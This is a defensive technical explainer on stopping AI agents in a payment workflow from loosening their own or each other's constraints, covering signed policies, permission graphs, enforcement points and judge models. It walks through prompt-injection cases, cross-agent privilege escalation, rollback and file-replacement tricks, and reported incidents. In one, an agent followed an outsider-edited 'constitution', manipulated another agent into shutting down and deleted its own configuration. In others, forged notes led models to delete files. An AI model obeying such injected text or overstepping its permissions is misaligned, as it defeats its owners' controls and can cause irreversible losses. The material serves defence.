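In a second test, an unprotected agent behaved unsafely in 106 of 361 workplace and personal tasks, and ActPlane prevented 78 of these cases. The other 28 involved harmful chat messages, harmful file contents or changes inside a service such as a database. ActPlane could therefore miss a change to the payment limit if the company kept the limit in a database, because only network traffic would be visible at the kernel level. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

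With 32 rules, ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of recorded agent work. With 100 rules, it added at most 8.4% to the running time of a more demanding job, compiling the Linux kernel.

None of these tests had an agent attack the checker that protects inherited rules, so the only evidence for that protection is the checker's design. The compiler translates the owner's rules as well as the agent's, so a compiler bug could weaken the owner's rules before ActPlane loads them. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless exclude the compiler from the trusted computing base, arguing that its bugs can weaken only the agent's own rules.

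### Signed policies and version numbers

Sometimes the finance manager wants to raise the limit, and the decision point must distinguish this from a change by the payer. The manager's software can sign the policy file with a key that no agent can use, and the decision point then loads the file only if the signature is valid.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the file is current. Suppose version 7 set a limit of €10,000 and the manager lowered it to €5,000 in version 8. The signature on version 7 is still valid, so an attacker with an old copy could put it back, which is called a *rollback attack*. To prevent this, the signature must also cover the version number, and the decision point must keep a record, which the agent can't change, of the highest number it has accepted. It will then reject version 7. If the manager later wants to restore the €10,000 limit, the software signs it as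 version 9. If a decision point misses an update, an expiry date also keeps it from using the old policy indefinitely.

Li and colleagues apply this idea to individual rules. In their proposal, each rule becomes a signed record:

`Sign(rule ID, hash of the text, check, scope, priority, expiry, version)`

The check is a condition that code can evaluate, and the hash links it to the text that people read. The software also signs a digest of all active rules, permissions, budgets and revocations. An agent must present the current digest with every critical request. If the manager adds a rule at 14:00, a payment request that carries the 13:55 digest fails. A rule that the coordinator left out of a handover would still apply, because the enforcement point checks it.

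The digest also covers the latest hash of the audit log, which changes whenever the system records a decision, so as written, agents working in parallel would repeatedly invalidate each other's digests. Li and colleagues present the design as a blueprint, and their AgentLeak test covered neither versioning nor delegation.

NVIDIA's *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* (2026) describes a simpler method in NemoClaw, the company's sandbox for agents. NemoClaw fixes the agent's file restrictions when it creates the sandbox and verifies the configuration directory with a hash. This check would reject an older configuration, but it would also reject a legitimate update until someone replaced the expected hash. NVIDIA states that even a prompt-injected agent can't relax its own policy, but offers no measurements to support this.

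Approval for a looser rule must also come from outside the conversation. Hossain and Mahmud's tool refuses protected changes even when the owner asks for them in the chat, because it can't distinguish the owner's messages from a stranger's. Otherwise, a stranger could persuade the agent to add them to the list of people who may contact it. The owner has to edit the file through a channel that requires a login.

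The finance manager could use an approval page that no agent can operate. Ordinary code should generate the page's description from the requested change, for example "Payment limit: €5,000 to €6,200". If the payer's model wrote the description, a hidden instruction could make it misleading.

### The payer's attempt to raise its limit

Suppose an invoice for €6,200 arrives with a hidden instruction to raise the limit and pay. The payer's model obeys and tries every route it can find:

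| What the payer tries | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Set `max_payment` to 6200 with the configuration tool | The tool refuses to change a protected field and logs the attempt |
| Edit `limits.json` from a shell | The kernel blocks the write |
| Replace the file by a route the kernel rule misses | The decision point finds no valid signature |
| Restore version 7, with its limit of €10,000 | The decision point has already accepted version 8 |
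| Claim in the payment request that the manager has approved a higher limit | The decision point ignores the claim and applies version 8 |

The payer could also delete the file or make it unreadable. Chen and colleagues point out that some programs treat unreadable settings as missing and fall back on a default. If the default were "no limit", deleting the file would be as effective as raising the limit, so the decision point must refuse payments when it has no valid policy.

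None of these protections stops the payer from splitting the invoice into two payments of €3,100, since each is below €5,000. The payment service can allow only one payment per invoice, but the payer could get around that with a false second invoice number, so the company also needs a limit on the total it pays each supplier over a given period.

If the invoice is genuine, the finance manager can log in and sign a permission for this payment alone, naming the supplier, the account, the invoice number and the amount. The payer's general limit stays at €5,000.

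## How agents are kept from rewriting each other's constraints

The protections just described stop the payer from raising its own limit, but another agent may be able to raise it. Suppose the company's agents all run under one system account, and each agent's tools refuse protected changes to its own settings. The payer can't edit `limits.json` and the reader can't edit `reader.json`, but each can edit the other's file. A hidden instruction in a supplier's email could make the reader raise the payer's limit to €6,200, and the payer could then lift the reader's restrictions. Both agents would pass a test of whether they can loosen their own constraints, even though constraint integrity has failed.

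### Following every path

The write permissions form a graph. Each agent is a point, and an arrow from one agent to another means that the first can change something that determines the second's constraints. The case above has arrows in both directions:

`reader ⇄ payer`

Suppose the company notices this and removes both arrows. It lets the reader maintain the checker's settings and the checker maintain the payer's:

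`reader → checker → payer`

Now no agent can change its own settings, and the reader has no access to `limits.json`. But the reader can still rewrite the checker's instructions so that the checker raises the limit. Under the untrusted-model assumption, the company can't count on the checker's model to refuse. Reviewing each agent alone would miss this flaw, and so would reviewing the reader and the payer together.

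The company therefore has to examine everything that an attacker could reach from the reader by following arrows:

`payer's settings ∉ Reach(reader)`

The symbol `∉` means "is not in". The same condition must hold for every other agent. This is easy to compute once the arrows are known, because a team of 20 agents has at most 380 arrows between different agents, and a standard graph search looks at each one at most once per starting point. In the example, removing the arrow from the checker to the payer is the better fix, because removing the one from the reader to the checker would leave the payer exposed to a hidden instruction in an invoice that the checker reviews.

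Finding all the arrows is harder, because settings files are only one source of them. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, model a network in which agents create other agents. A main agent is at the top, and every other agent has exactly one parent. The model includes three *invariants*, conditions that must always hold:

- **Termination.** An agent may stop another only if it has the right to stop agents and is either the other agent's parent or the main agent.
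- **Memory.** A new agent may have access to all of its parent's memory, a selected part or none, depending on the mode set at its creation.
- **Resources.** An agent may use only what its role allows: `Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b))`, where `ρ(b)` is the role of agent `b` and `τ` lists the resources for that role.

Cai and colleagues showed violations in OpenClaw, including one in which a newly created agent could stop its sibling. They reproduced the weaknesses with models from five other vendors, which suggests the fault is in the agent software rather than one model.

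Each violation can add an arrow. If an attacker has planted a false approval in the coordinator's memory, a payer that inherits this memory also inherits the false approval. If the payer proceeds when the checker doesn't answer, and any agent can stop the checker, then any agent can remove a constraint. The three invariants also leave a gap because they tie a new agent's resources to its role but not to its parent's authority. A compromised coordinator that is allowed to assign any role could create an agent more powerful than itself. The attenuation rule from the section on delegation closes this gap.

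### Coding agents in a shared workspace

The two-agent problem has already appeared in widely used products, including GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. In September 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger described *cross-agent privilege escalation*, in which coding agents on the same machine change each other's configurations. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025) summarizes the finding. Rehberger had previously shown that a prompt injection could make Copilot edit its own settings so that later actions no longer needed the user's approval. Some vendors then stopped their agents from changing their own settings, but this didn't help when a second agent could write to the same files. Rehberger considered the attack practical with the tools and defaults of the time.

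Current products protect more of these files. Anthropic says its Claude Code program enforces permission rules and that instructions to the model don't change them. The program's protected folders include `.claude`, which holds Claude Code's project settings, and `.vscode` and `.idea`, which belong to code editors. Anthropic says Claude Code never automatically approves writes to protected folders unless the user has made available a mode that bypasses permissions. It warns that in that mode, the program skips permission prompts for these folders too.

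Claude Code also ignores some settings that another agent might have planted. According to Anthropic, if a project's settings files request the bypass mode, the session starts in manual mode instead. The same request takes effect if it is in the personal settings file in the user's home folder, so other agents must not be able to change that file either. When Claude Code's automatic mode is on, a second model reviews each message to another agent before delivery. This may stop some attempts to recruit a second agent, but a reviewing model can't serve as a reference monitor.

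OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a similar protection in Codex, the company's coding agent. The standard profile for editing a project keeps the `.codex` folder read-only unless someone overrides this. The user can make other folders read-only, including those of a second agent, and an administrator can limit which profiles users may choose. A read-only rule blocks creating, changing, renaming and deleting files, so it also prevents the replacement trick from the previous section. OpenAI labels the feature as beta.

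These protections work well for listed folders, but someone has to add to the list each time the company installs another agent. The evidence for them comes from vendors' descriptions of their own products, not from attacks on several agents running together.

Running the agents in a *container*, an isolated environment on the same machine, helps only if the container isolates the files too. According to Docker's *Workspace trust*, an agent in a Docker sandbox can change any file in the workspace, including editor settings and scripts that run automatically later. By default, these changes appear immediately on the user's own machine. Docker advises users to review them as they would a contribution from an untrusted stranger.

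### Shared policy files

A company with many agents may prefer one central policy file to a separate file for each agent. The finance manager then changes the limit once, and no agent is left with an old value. But in the graph, this file has an arrow to every agent, so anyone who can write to it can loosen every agent's constraints with one change.

MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, lists this kind of configuration change as technique AML.T0081. According to its entry, *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, such a change outlasts the agent that made it and affects every agent that shares the configuration. Restarting the compromised reader would therefore not restore the limit. The entry covers changes to system prompts, knowledge sources and tool settings, as well as switching off human approval.

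*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes injected agents that use their ordinary tools to modify configurations or reconfigure online services, so the attacker doesn't need a software bug. This is one of 193 threats in the paper's catalogue, which Nguyen and colleagues drafted with generative AI and had an expert review. The catalogue is useful as a checklist, but it doesn't show how often the threats occur.

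A company can keep most of the benefit of a central file and reduce the damage from one bad change by combining central and local limits:

`effective limit = min(central limit, local limit)`

With a central limit of €5,000 and a local limit of €3,000, the payer can spend €3,000, the lower of the two. Raising only the central limit to €10,000 keeps the payer at €3,000, and raising only the local limit to €6,200 lets it spend €5,000. An attacker has to change both limits to get past €5,000, so the two files need different owners. The drawback is that a legitimate increase may also require two changes.

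### Rules that an outsider could edit

An agent may also follow rules in a document that the company doesn't control. *Agents of Chaos* reports that a researcher who didn't own an agent called Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for a group chat. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, and the researcher could still edit the document.

The researcher then added "holidays" to the constitution, on which agents should behave in particular ways. One holiday called for Ash to make other agents shut down. When the researcher told Ash to check the constitution, Ash sent another agent a manipulative email to get it to shut down. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed people from the chat server when asked to enforce the list. Ash shared the link to the constitution with another agent without being asked, which could have given the researcher influence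 over that agent too.

A hash of Ash's memory file would not have revealed the later edits, because the file contained only a link to the rules and the link stayed the same. The company can fix this by storing the rules themselves in the file, or by storing a hash of the approved version beside the link. If it stores a hash, ordinary code must check the document against it each time the code loads the document.

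This was a single case with one agent, so it shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it works. Elsewhere in the study, an agent rejected more than 14 variations of a message with fake administrator tags. Resisting such obvious commands evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will resist a rule it has already accepted as legitimate.

### Separate accounts and owners

The most direct remedy is to give each agent its own system account and workspace. The operating system then blocks the agent that reads invoices from writing to the files of the agent that pays them, whatever tool it uses. But the agents can no longer work on the same files. Two coding agents would each need a copy of the project, and someone would have to merge their changes. This is less of a problem for the invoice agents, because they can exchange signed messages instead of sharing files.

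Each settings file should also have one owner, just as stored outputs have a single writer. For constraints, the owner should be a person or an administrative service, because an attacker who compromised an owning agent could reach every other agent's settings. The owner must also control the file's directory so that an agent can't replace the file. Routine changes then have to wait until the owner is available.

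Agents can instead fetch their policy, read-only, from a central service that signs it, with the version checks described in the previous section. This removes the agents' write access to the policy, but anyone who steals the signing key can loosen every agent's constraints at once. If the service fails, the agents can continue with their last valid policy until it expires, and then they must stop. A short expiry time therefore makes outages more disruptive.

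### The proposer cannot approve

Agents sometimes have good reasons to request a looser constraint, such as when the payer receives a genuine invoice for €6,200. Under *separation of duties*, whoever proposes a change cannot approve it. The decision point has to enforce this rule using authenticated identities. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher changed their display name to match that of the owner of an agent called Ash. Ash noticed the change in the existing chat but accepted the false name in a new private channel, and the researcher then had it delete its own configuration files and reassign administrative access.

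Agents with different identities are not always independent. Requiring a second agent's approval achieves nothing if the coordinator can create that agent and have it approve the coordinator's own request. The proposer should therefore have no control over the approver, direct or indirect. Even an independent approver can follow the same hidden instruction if it reads the same invoice, so a person must approve any change that loosens a constraint.

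The choice of who approves an agent's requests is also a constraint, because an agent that could change it could choose its own approver. Codex, for example, has a setting for who reviews approval requests, which OpenAI lists among the defaults in Codex's local configuration file.

Nguyen and colleagues describe how one operation by five agents can produce five requests for human approval, and how, as requests accumulate, people begin to approve them without reading. A short summary can also hide what the agents will do, for instance when "Update customer record" stands for a direct change to a live database. Some systems approve a request automatically if nobody responds in time, so an attacker could submit one on Friday with a two-hour deadline. Nguyen and colleagues recommend refusing unanswered requests by default and requiring several approvers where a single mistake would be serious.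 The company can reduce the number of requests by letting agents tighten their constraints freely and asking a person only about changes that loosen them.

### What can be checked in advance

The graph search is reliable only while the arrows stay the same. If the reader's change gives the checker access to another file, or the coordinator creates a new agent, the graph has new arrows. The company wants to know in advance whether any sequence of such changes could give an agent write access to `limits.json`.

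Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this problem with an *access matrix*. It has a row for each *subject*, such as a person or program, and a column for each *object*, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object:

| | `limits.json` | Invoice records |
|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | own, read, write | read |
| Reader | | read, write |
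| Payer | read | read |

Commands change the matrix. A command can first test whether certain rights are present, and then add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. For example, this command lets the owner of a file give someone else write access:

`if own in (x, file) then enter write into (y, file)`

A right *leaks* when a command enters it into a cell that didn't contain it. The system is *safe* for that right if no sequence of commands can cause a leak. The finance manager can legitimately grant write access, so a test that includes the manager will always find a leak. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend removing trusted subjects from the matrix before running the test. The test then shows what the agents could do without the manager's help.

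Harrison and colleagues proved that safety is *undecidable* in general, which means that no algorithm can give the correct answer for every protection system. They showed how to turn any *Turing machine*, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, into a protection system. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, the symbols and the machine's states become rights, and each step becomes a command. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject. The right that represents the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could decide safety for every protection system could therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine ever reaches its final state, and no algorithm can do that.

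Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in other parts of the Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman paper, but the main result stands. They also proved that it is undecidable whether a particular subject can obtain a particular right to a particular object. The company is asking this kind of question when it asks whether the payer can obtain a particular right to `limits.json`.

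The result rules out a checker that works for all systems, but it may still be possible to prove a given system safe. Harrison and colleagues also examined restricted systems. If each command performs only one operation, an algorithm can decide safety, but few real systems meet this restriction, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. An algorithm can also decide safety if no command creates subjects or objects, but the computation can take impractically long. Agent systems that create new agents and let them grant permissions have the features that make the general problem hard.

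The *take-grant* model shows how much simpler rules can help. It represents rights as labeled arrows in a graph and allows only four kinds of change:

- **Take:** a subject with the `take` right over another can acquire any right the other has.
- **Grant:** a subject with the `grant` right over another can give it any right the subject itself has.
- **Create:** a subject can create a new subject or object and receive rights over it.
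- **Remove:** a subject can give up its own rights.

If the checker can write to `limits.json` and the payer has the `take` right over the checker, the payer can acquire write access to the file. An algorithm can find every such possibility in time proportional to the size of the graph, even with no limit on the number of new objects. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* credits this result to Jones, Lipton and Snyder, who published it in the same year as the undecidability proof. The model is too simple to express a rule such as "the payer may take the checker's read rights but not its write rights".

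The rules for changing agents' permissions should be simple, even if the permissions themselves are detailed. Tripunitara and Li give an example in which the only command that grants read access requires the grantor to have it already. Nobody has it at the start, so nobody can ever get it, and we can tell this without examining possible sequences of commands. The company can use the same argument for `limits.json`. If no agent can write to it at the start, and agents can only pass on rights they already have, no agent can gain write access through handovers or the creation of new agents.

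This argument fails if the company adds a command that creates the missing right, such as "the checker may edit the payer's limit while the finance manager is on leave". The manager can avoid the need for this exception by signing permissions for the expected large invoices before leaving, or by naming another person to approve them.

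## How each request is checked before it takes effect

The payer is about to send €1,840 to a supplier for invoice 7731. It has a certificate, the reader's signed invoice record, the checker's signed approval and a narrowed macaroon, and it can't change its own limit. These safeguards protect the company only if a component checks them while it can still stop the payment. The enforcement point does this by intercepting each call to the company's payment tool and requesting a decision from a decision point.

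### One payment in six steps

At 14:02 the payer calls the payment tool with an amount, an account and an invoice number. The enforcement point holds the call while the decision point carries out the first five steps:

1. It identifies the caller from the certificate on the mutual TLS connection and verifies the signatures on the reader's record and the checker's approval.
2. It checks the expiry times and message numbers, which expose a replayed approval.
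3. It recomputes the macaroon's tag, which shows that the authority comes from the finance manager and that nobody has removed a caveat. It also checks the list of revoked tokens.
4. It compares the amount, account and invoice number in the call with the macaroon's caveats, the reader's record and the latest signed policy.
5. It writes the call, the verdict and the reason to an append-only log.
6. The enforcement point passes the call to the bank or refuses it.

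Each step relies on the ones before it. Message numbers can be trusted only after the signatures have passed. The decision point can't select the limits that apply until an earlier check has established whose authority the payer is using. The early checks are fast and reject forged calls before the policy check, which may need a database. A stranger who sends thousands of forged calls therefore can't tie up the database.

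The software writes the log entry before it makes the payment. If it paid first and crashed before writing the entry, it would find no trace of the payment after restarting and might pay again. With the entry already written, a crash leaves an entry without a result, and someone can ask the bank whether the payment went through. A second entry then records the bank's answer.

In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) built a monitor that rejects outdated records. It initially accepted a record dated 600 seconds in the future because the record's computed age was negative. Leong fixed this by also rejecting records dated more than five seconds ahead.

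The policy check must examine the real target of a call. In one of Leong's tests, the models were allowed to delete files only in the folder `/workspace/temp`, which contained a link to a folder elsewhere. They tried 34 times to delete files through that link. A check of the path's text alone would have allowed every attempt, while a check that followed the link first refused them all. For a payment, the decision point has to examine the account number that will go to the bank, not the supplier's name next to it.

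### Where the enforcement point sits

A company can put the enforcement point in several places:

| Placement | What it sees | What can go around it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent framework | Each tool call, its arguments and the conversation that led to it | Code that the agent writes and runs itself |
| In a separate process beside the agent | The calls that the agent sends through it | Any connection that the network settings don't force through it, and changes to local files |
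| At a gateway in front of the tools | Calls from all the agents, so it can apply shared limits | A direct connection to the service with a valid credential, and anything on the agent's own machine |
| In the operating system | Files, program starts and network connections, whichever tool or script causes them | Changes inside a remote service, which look like ordinary network traffic |

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) treats the layer where the check runs as an engineering choice, as long as every action must pass the check before it runs. But different layers catch different violations. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, enforcement in the operating system detected 77.2% of violations, about twice as many as three alternatives that examined only tool calls. The alternatives missed more because agents could hide a forbidden action in a script.

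A gateway is a good place to check payments, because the operating system can't read the amount in an encrypted request to the bank. The gateway should also hold the only credential for the bank, so the payer can't log in even if it finds another network route. The operating system can still protect the files on the payer's machine. A later section covers requests that never reach any enforcement point.

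Some companies use agents from an outside provider that supplies logs but no way to intercept an action. Kaptein and colleagues point out that checks can then detect a violation only after it has happened, which is too late for a payment that the bank can't reverse.

### Rules that depend on history

Reading an email and paying a supplier are both permitted, but paying an account number that has just arrived by email is risky. To detect this, the decision point needs to know what happened earlier. Kaptein and colleagues define a rule `j` as a function with four inputs:

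`π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]`

`A` is the agent with its registered details. `P_i` is its path so far, a list of steps, each with a type, an input and an output. `s*` is the action it proposes, and `Σ` is information the decision point keeps about all the agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. The same inputs must always give the same result so an auditor can reproduce a decision.

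Ordinary access control is a special case of checking requests before they take effect, in which the check uses only the agent and the type of action. Instructions in a prompt make some actions less likely but can't stop any of them, so they don't count as a check.

If several rules apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their results:

`v = 1 − (1 − π_1)(1 − π_2)…`

Results of 0.2 and 0.5 give a total of 0.6. This is the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent, and violations of related rules often aren't. Rules that return only 0 or 1 are simpler for payments, since a single 1 then makes the total 1.

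Suppose the company wants to prohibit payments to any account first seen in an email during the same task. Let `N` be the set of such accounts, which the decision point keeps in `Σ`:

`π(A, P_i, s*, Σ) = 1 if s* pays an account in N, and 0 otherwise`

A thief who has got into the supplier's mailbox then sends an invoice with a new account number:

| Time | Event | Decision point |
|---|---|---|
| 13:58 | The task starts | The supplier's known account ends in 4471 |
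| 14:00 | The reader opens an email with an account ending in 9020 | Adds 9020 to `N` |
| 14:01 | The misled coordinator enters 9020 in the supplier register | Leaves `N` unchanged |
| 14:02 | The payer proposes a payment to 9020 | Computes `π = 1`, so the enforcement point refuses |

A rule that allowed payments to any registered account would have allowed the 14:02 payment, because the coordinator had just registered the account. Checking only the payer's own path wouldn't have been enough either, because the reader had opened the email. The decision point can update `N` after each email and then look up one account for each payment, without searching the whole history.

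Because `N` covers only one task, the payer can still pay the thief's account in a later task if the account stays in the register. The company can prevent this by keeping each new account in `N` until the finance manager has confirmed it by calling a known number, though genuine changes of bank account will then take longer.

Kaptein and colleagues present a conceptual framework without experiments, so the evidence on how well such rules work has to come from elsewhere.

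### Tests of shared session state

*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) converts several agents' screen actions, API calls and tool calls into a common format and checks them all at one enforcement point, which also records what data the agents have seen. If one agent looks up a contact, the system records the phone number and its source. If another agent then puts that number in an email, the system can block the action, even if the second agent has no record of where the number came from. These checks use only what the system itself has observed, not what agents claim about their data.

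OpenAgentFlow applies fixed rules first, then uses language models to decide some of the remaining cases. In a test with 300 prepared actions, 172 of which it should have blocked, it decided 282 correctly. It missed eight attacks and blocked ten harmless actions. The fixed rules alone decided 280 correctly, and 99% of their decisions took less than half a millisecond.

An existing rule checker, AgentSpec, blocked no attacks when it received only the current action. When it also received the earlier actions from the session, it decided 279 of the 300 cases correctly. Most of OpenAgentFlow's benefit therefore came from the session history, not the rest of its design. The test favored systems that remember earlier actions, because 158 of the 172 attacks moved data from one application or tool to another.

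The failures occurred when the fixed rules had to recognize sensitive values. The rules missed all ten attacks that disguised a sensitive value and blocked all ten harmless values that resembled one, such as order numbers and room codes. An account number written out in words could get past the payment rule above in the same way. A safer rule would allow payments only to accounts the company has already confirmed, so it would block payments to any unrecognized account.

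A separate test of 20 cases examined how the system tracks where data came from. The system got 19 right, but in five of them the expected answer was to allow a disguised value, so the score partly confirms a known gap.

The researchers also added rules while the system was running. The six main rules took effect without changes to the agents, but three of the 30 test cases failed. A short number and part of a phone number each matched a stored phone number by accident, and the comparison of email addresses was case-sensitive.

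In 98 usable runs on an Android emulator, where agents operated real applications, OpenAgentFlow blocked 82.5% of attacks and wrongly blocked 3.5% of harmless actions. It blocked 95.3% of attacks in the 300-case test, which used prepared actions, so such tests may overstate how well it works in live use.

### Fixed rules or a model as judge

A language model can judge cases for which nobody has written a rule. Agentic-ZTA takes this approach furthest by building the decision point itself from agents. (It is unrelated to Agent-ZTA, the model by Khan and Syed that restricts authority after an incident.) In Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-ZTA*, three core agents examine identity, certificates and threats, and any of them can refuse a request. If none does, supporting agents add their assessments. Each agent `i` reports a trust score `s_i` and its confidence `c_i`, and ordinary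 code computes a weighted average:

`T = Σ(c_i × s_i) / Σ c_i`

Here `Σ` means a sum. The system allows the request if `T` reaches a threshold, for instance 0.70 for a less sensitive area.

Roy and colleagues tested Agentic-ZTA on 160 synthetic requests in a simulated military network, using the Llama 3.1 model. The system decided 95% of the requests correctly, allowing three it should have refused and refusing five it should have allowed. Three traced requests took between 46 and 134 seconds. A program that applied the same policies as fixed rules made no errors and decided a request in less than a millisecond. The broker described earlier needed a few microseconds.

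Roy and colleagues argue that agents can still be worthwhile because they explain their decisions and can respond to threats that no rule covers. The experiment doesn't test whether agents can respond to such threats, since fixed rules were enough to decide all 160 requests. Such a delay might be acceptable for a supplier payment, but it would make an agent with hundreds of tool calls unusable.

The larger problem is that the text a judge model reads can mislead it. To decide whether a payment matches an invoice, the judge has to read the invoice, and an attacker may have written it. Showing the judge only the amount and account number reduces this risk but removes most of the context that made a model useful.

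A model's verdict can also depend on the wording of the question. Leong gave GPT-4.1-mini forged notes authorizing file deletion and asked it to analyze them. With one instruction, the model expressed doubt about the note in 141 of 150 trials and deleted files in six. With a longer instruction that ended by telling it to proceed with the user's request, the model expressed no doubt in any of the 150 trials and deleted files in all of them. Other models expressed doubt too readily. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for a harmless maintenance note in every trial.

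Using several agents may not protect Agentic-ZTA from hostile text, because they all run on the same model and text that misleads one may mislead the others. Roy and colleagues say that a single compromised agent can never allow access by itself, but it can change the decision by raising the average trust score, which is weighted by each agent's confidence. Suppose two core agents each report a trust score of 0.8, two supporting agents each report 0.2, and all four have a confidence of 0.5. The average is 0.5, and the system refuses the request. If hostile text makes one supporting agent report a score and confidence of 1, the average rises to 0.76 and the system allows the request.

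Having a separate model check an agent's actions doesn't always stop more attacks than putting the policy in the agent's own prompt. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), attacks succeeded in 14.8% and 13.2% of cases on two test sets when Claude Sonnet 5 had the policy in its prompt. When separate models without special training judged the proposed actions, the rates ranged from 10.5% to 16.6%. A judge trained for the task reduced them to 8.2% and 7.9%.

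Rules and models work better together. On 1,220 recorded agent actions, the model Qwen3.8-27B alone caught 98.6% of unsafe actions but intervened in 11.4% of safe ones. OpenAgentFlow, which used earlier checks to select the 41% of actions that needed this model's judgment, caught 96.6% of unsafe actions and intervened in 2% of safe ones.

For payments, the company can let the model block requests that the fixed rules allow, but never approve requests that the rules reject. An attacker who misleads the model then gains nothing beyond what the rules already allow, although false alarms can still delay genuine payments.

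### Rules in the prompt and outside it

The easiest place to put a rule is the agent's prompt. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this a "Pretty Please" policy and advises against it wherever code could enforce the rule. Its effectiveness depends heavily on the model. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), compliance with a regulation in the system prompt ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. When the prompt stated the penalty for a violation, some models weighed the penalty against the benefits of breaking the rule instead of treating the rule as a ban.

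Leong tested 29 models that had a tool for deleting files. One note in the model's memory told it to preserve a project folder, and a forged note called for a cleanup. With 50 versions of the forged note, this produced 14,294 valid trials. The failure rate depends on what counts as a failure:

| What counts as a failure | Average of the 29 models |
|---|---|
| A call to delete the protected folder by name | 1.2% |
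| A call to delete that folder or one that contains it | 12.9% |
| Any call to delete files | 20.2% |

Leong chose the narrowest definition before the experiment and the middle one after seeing the data. But the middle one is closer to the actual harm, because deleting a folder normally deletes everything inside it. The revised paper no longer relies on the 1.2% figure alone.

The system prompt in this experiment didn't prohibit deletion. In trials where the prompt did prohibit it, 15 models attempted a deletion 1.8% of the time, and GPT-4.1-mini made 120 of the 132 attempts. With a different set of forged notes, the rate for 34 models was 3.7%, with nearly all attempts coming from GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. An explicit ban therefore worked for most models, including recent ones, but a company can't assume it will work for the model it uses.

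A model that resists one wording may accept another. In a test without an explicit ban, GPT-5.5 never obeyed forged notes with crude markers such as "SYSTEM-ROOT", but it obeyed calmer versions in 81 to 100% of trials.

Leong then tested checks outside the model in 1,350 trials with three models. The monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records before a model could read them. In other trials, the models tried 83 times to delete files outside the permitted folder and failed every time. These results follow from the design of the checks, so they show that the code worked, not how well it would withstand an attacker who adapts. The monitor also didn't stop harmful requests within the permitted limits. When a correctly signed record asked for a deletion inside the permitted folder, the model carried it out in 31 of 42 trials.

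### Refusal when information is missing

When the decision point checks a payment, the list of revoked tokens may be out of date, the policy file unreadable or the database of known accounts offline. Under *refusal by default*, it allows the payment only if every required check has succeeded, and it treats a check that couldn't run as failed. Otherwise an attacker who can't pass a check could disable it instead.

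The system has to refuse a request if any required check gets no response. Agentic-ZTA refuses a request if none of its core agents responds. But if the identity agent responds and the threat agent doesn't, its algorithm continues without the threat agent. Anyone who can crash or overload the threat agent can therefore prevent it from blocking a request. A stricter version would list the agents required for each type of request and refuse the request if any of them fails to respond.

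An outage also stops genuine payments. The company can reduce the disruption by running a second copy of the decision point and letting the finance manager approve urgent payments through a separate login. The enforcement point shouldn't switch to a more permissive mode automatically, because an attacker could then cause an outage to trigger the switch.

An agent may try again after a refusal. In Leong's tests, models without permission to delete files tried to do so 123 times in 105 trials. The enforcement point must check every attempt in full and log it, since repeated refusals may be the first sign that someone has misled the agent.

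### Between the check and the payment

A request can pass every check and still do something the checks didn't approve if conditions change before it takes effect. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. Suppose the payer's call refers to a file with the payment details. The decision point reads the file and sees €1,840. The payer then changes the amount to €4,840, and the payment tool reads the changed file. To prevent this, the enforcement point should copy the details, check that copy and send the same copy to the bank.

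Leong's test program left such a gap because it gave the model the original text instead of the approved copy after the monitor had approved a record. The two were identical in the tests, but if something changed the original after approval, the model would read unchecked text. Leong lists this kind of timing problem among the attacks the tests didn't cover.

Simultaneous requests cause a similar problem. If the company allows €5,000 per supplier each week and two payments of €3,000 arrive together, both may be approved because each is checked before the other is recorded. The company then pays €6,000. The decision point can prevent this by checking the total and reserving the amount in a single database operation that no other request can interrupt. The second payment then exceeds the remaining €2,000. If the bank rejects the first payment, the decision point releases the reservation.

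Human approval creates the longest gap between checking a request and carrying it out. If the finance manager approves a payment at 13:00 and the payer sends it at 15:00, someone may have revoked the payer's authority or reported the supplier's mailbox as compromised in the meantime. The decision point should therefore repeat all its checks just before the money leaves, and the approval should contain a hash of the exact payment details.

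## When a correctly signed message carries harmful content

The thief with access to the supplier's mailbox can get an invoice naming a bank account ending in 9020 past every signature check. The company's mail server confirms that the email came from the supplier's domain, the reader copies the account number correctly and signs its record, and the coordinator forwards the record unchanged.

A signature answers only one of the three questions the company needs to ask about the record:

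| Question | How the company can answer it | The thief's invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Is it authentic? Did the reader produce this record, and has anyone changed it? | Check the signature | Authentic |
| Is it true? Does the account belong to the supplier? | Call the supplier on a known number | False |
| Is it safe to act on? May a value from this source decide where money goes? | Apply a rule about sources | Unsafe |

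Software can record where a new account number came from and prevent an email from setting the account, even though it can't verify that the number is correct.

An attacker's email can do harm without containing any instructions. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) lists data injection as a separate attack from prompt injection, and some defenses stop only one of them.

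### How injected text spreads between agents

An authentic message can also carry instructions from one agent to the next. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) gave an early account of injected text that copies itself from agent to agent. With GPT-4o, such text led multi-agent systems to take harmful actions over 80% of the time, according to the summary in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025).

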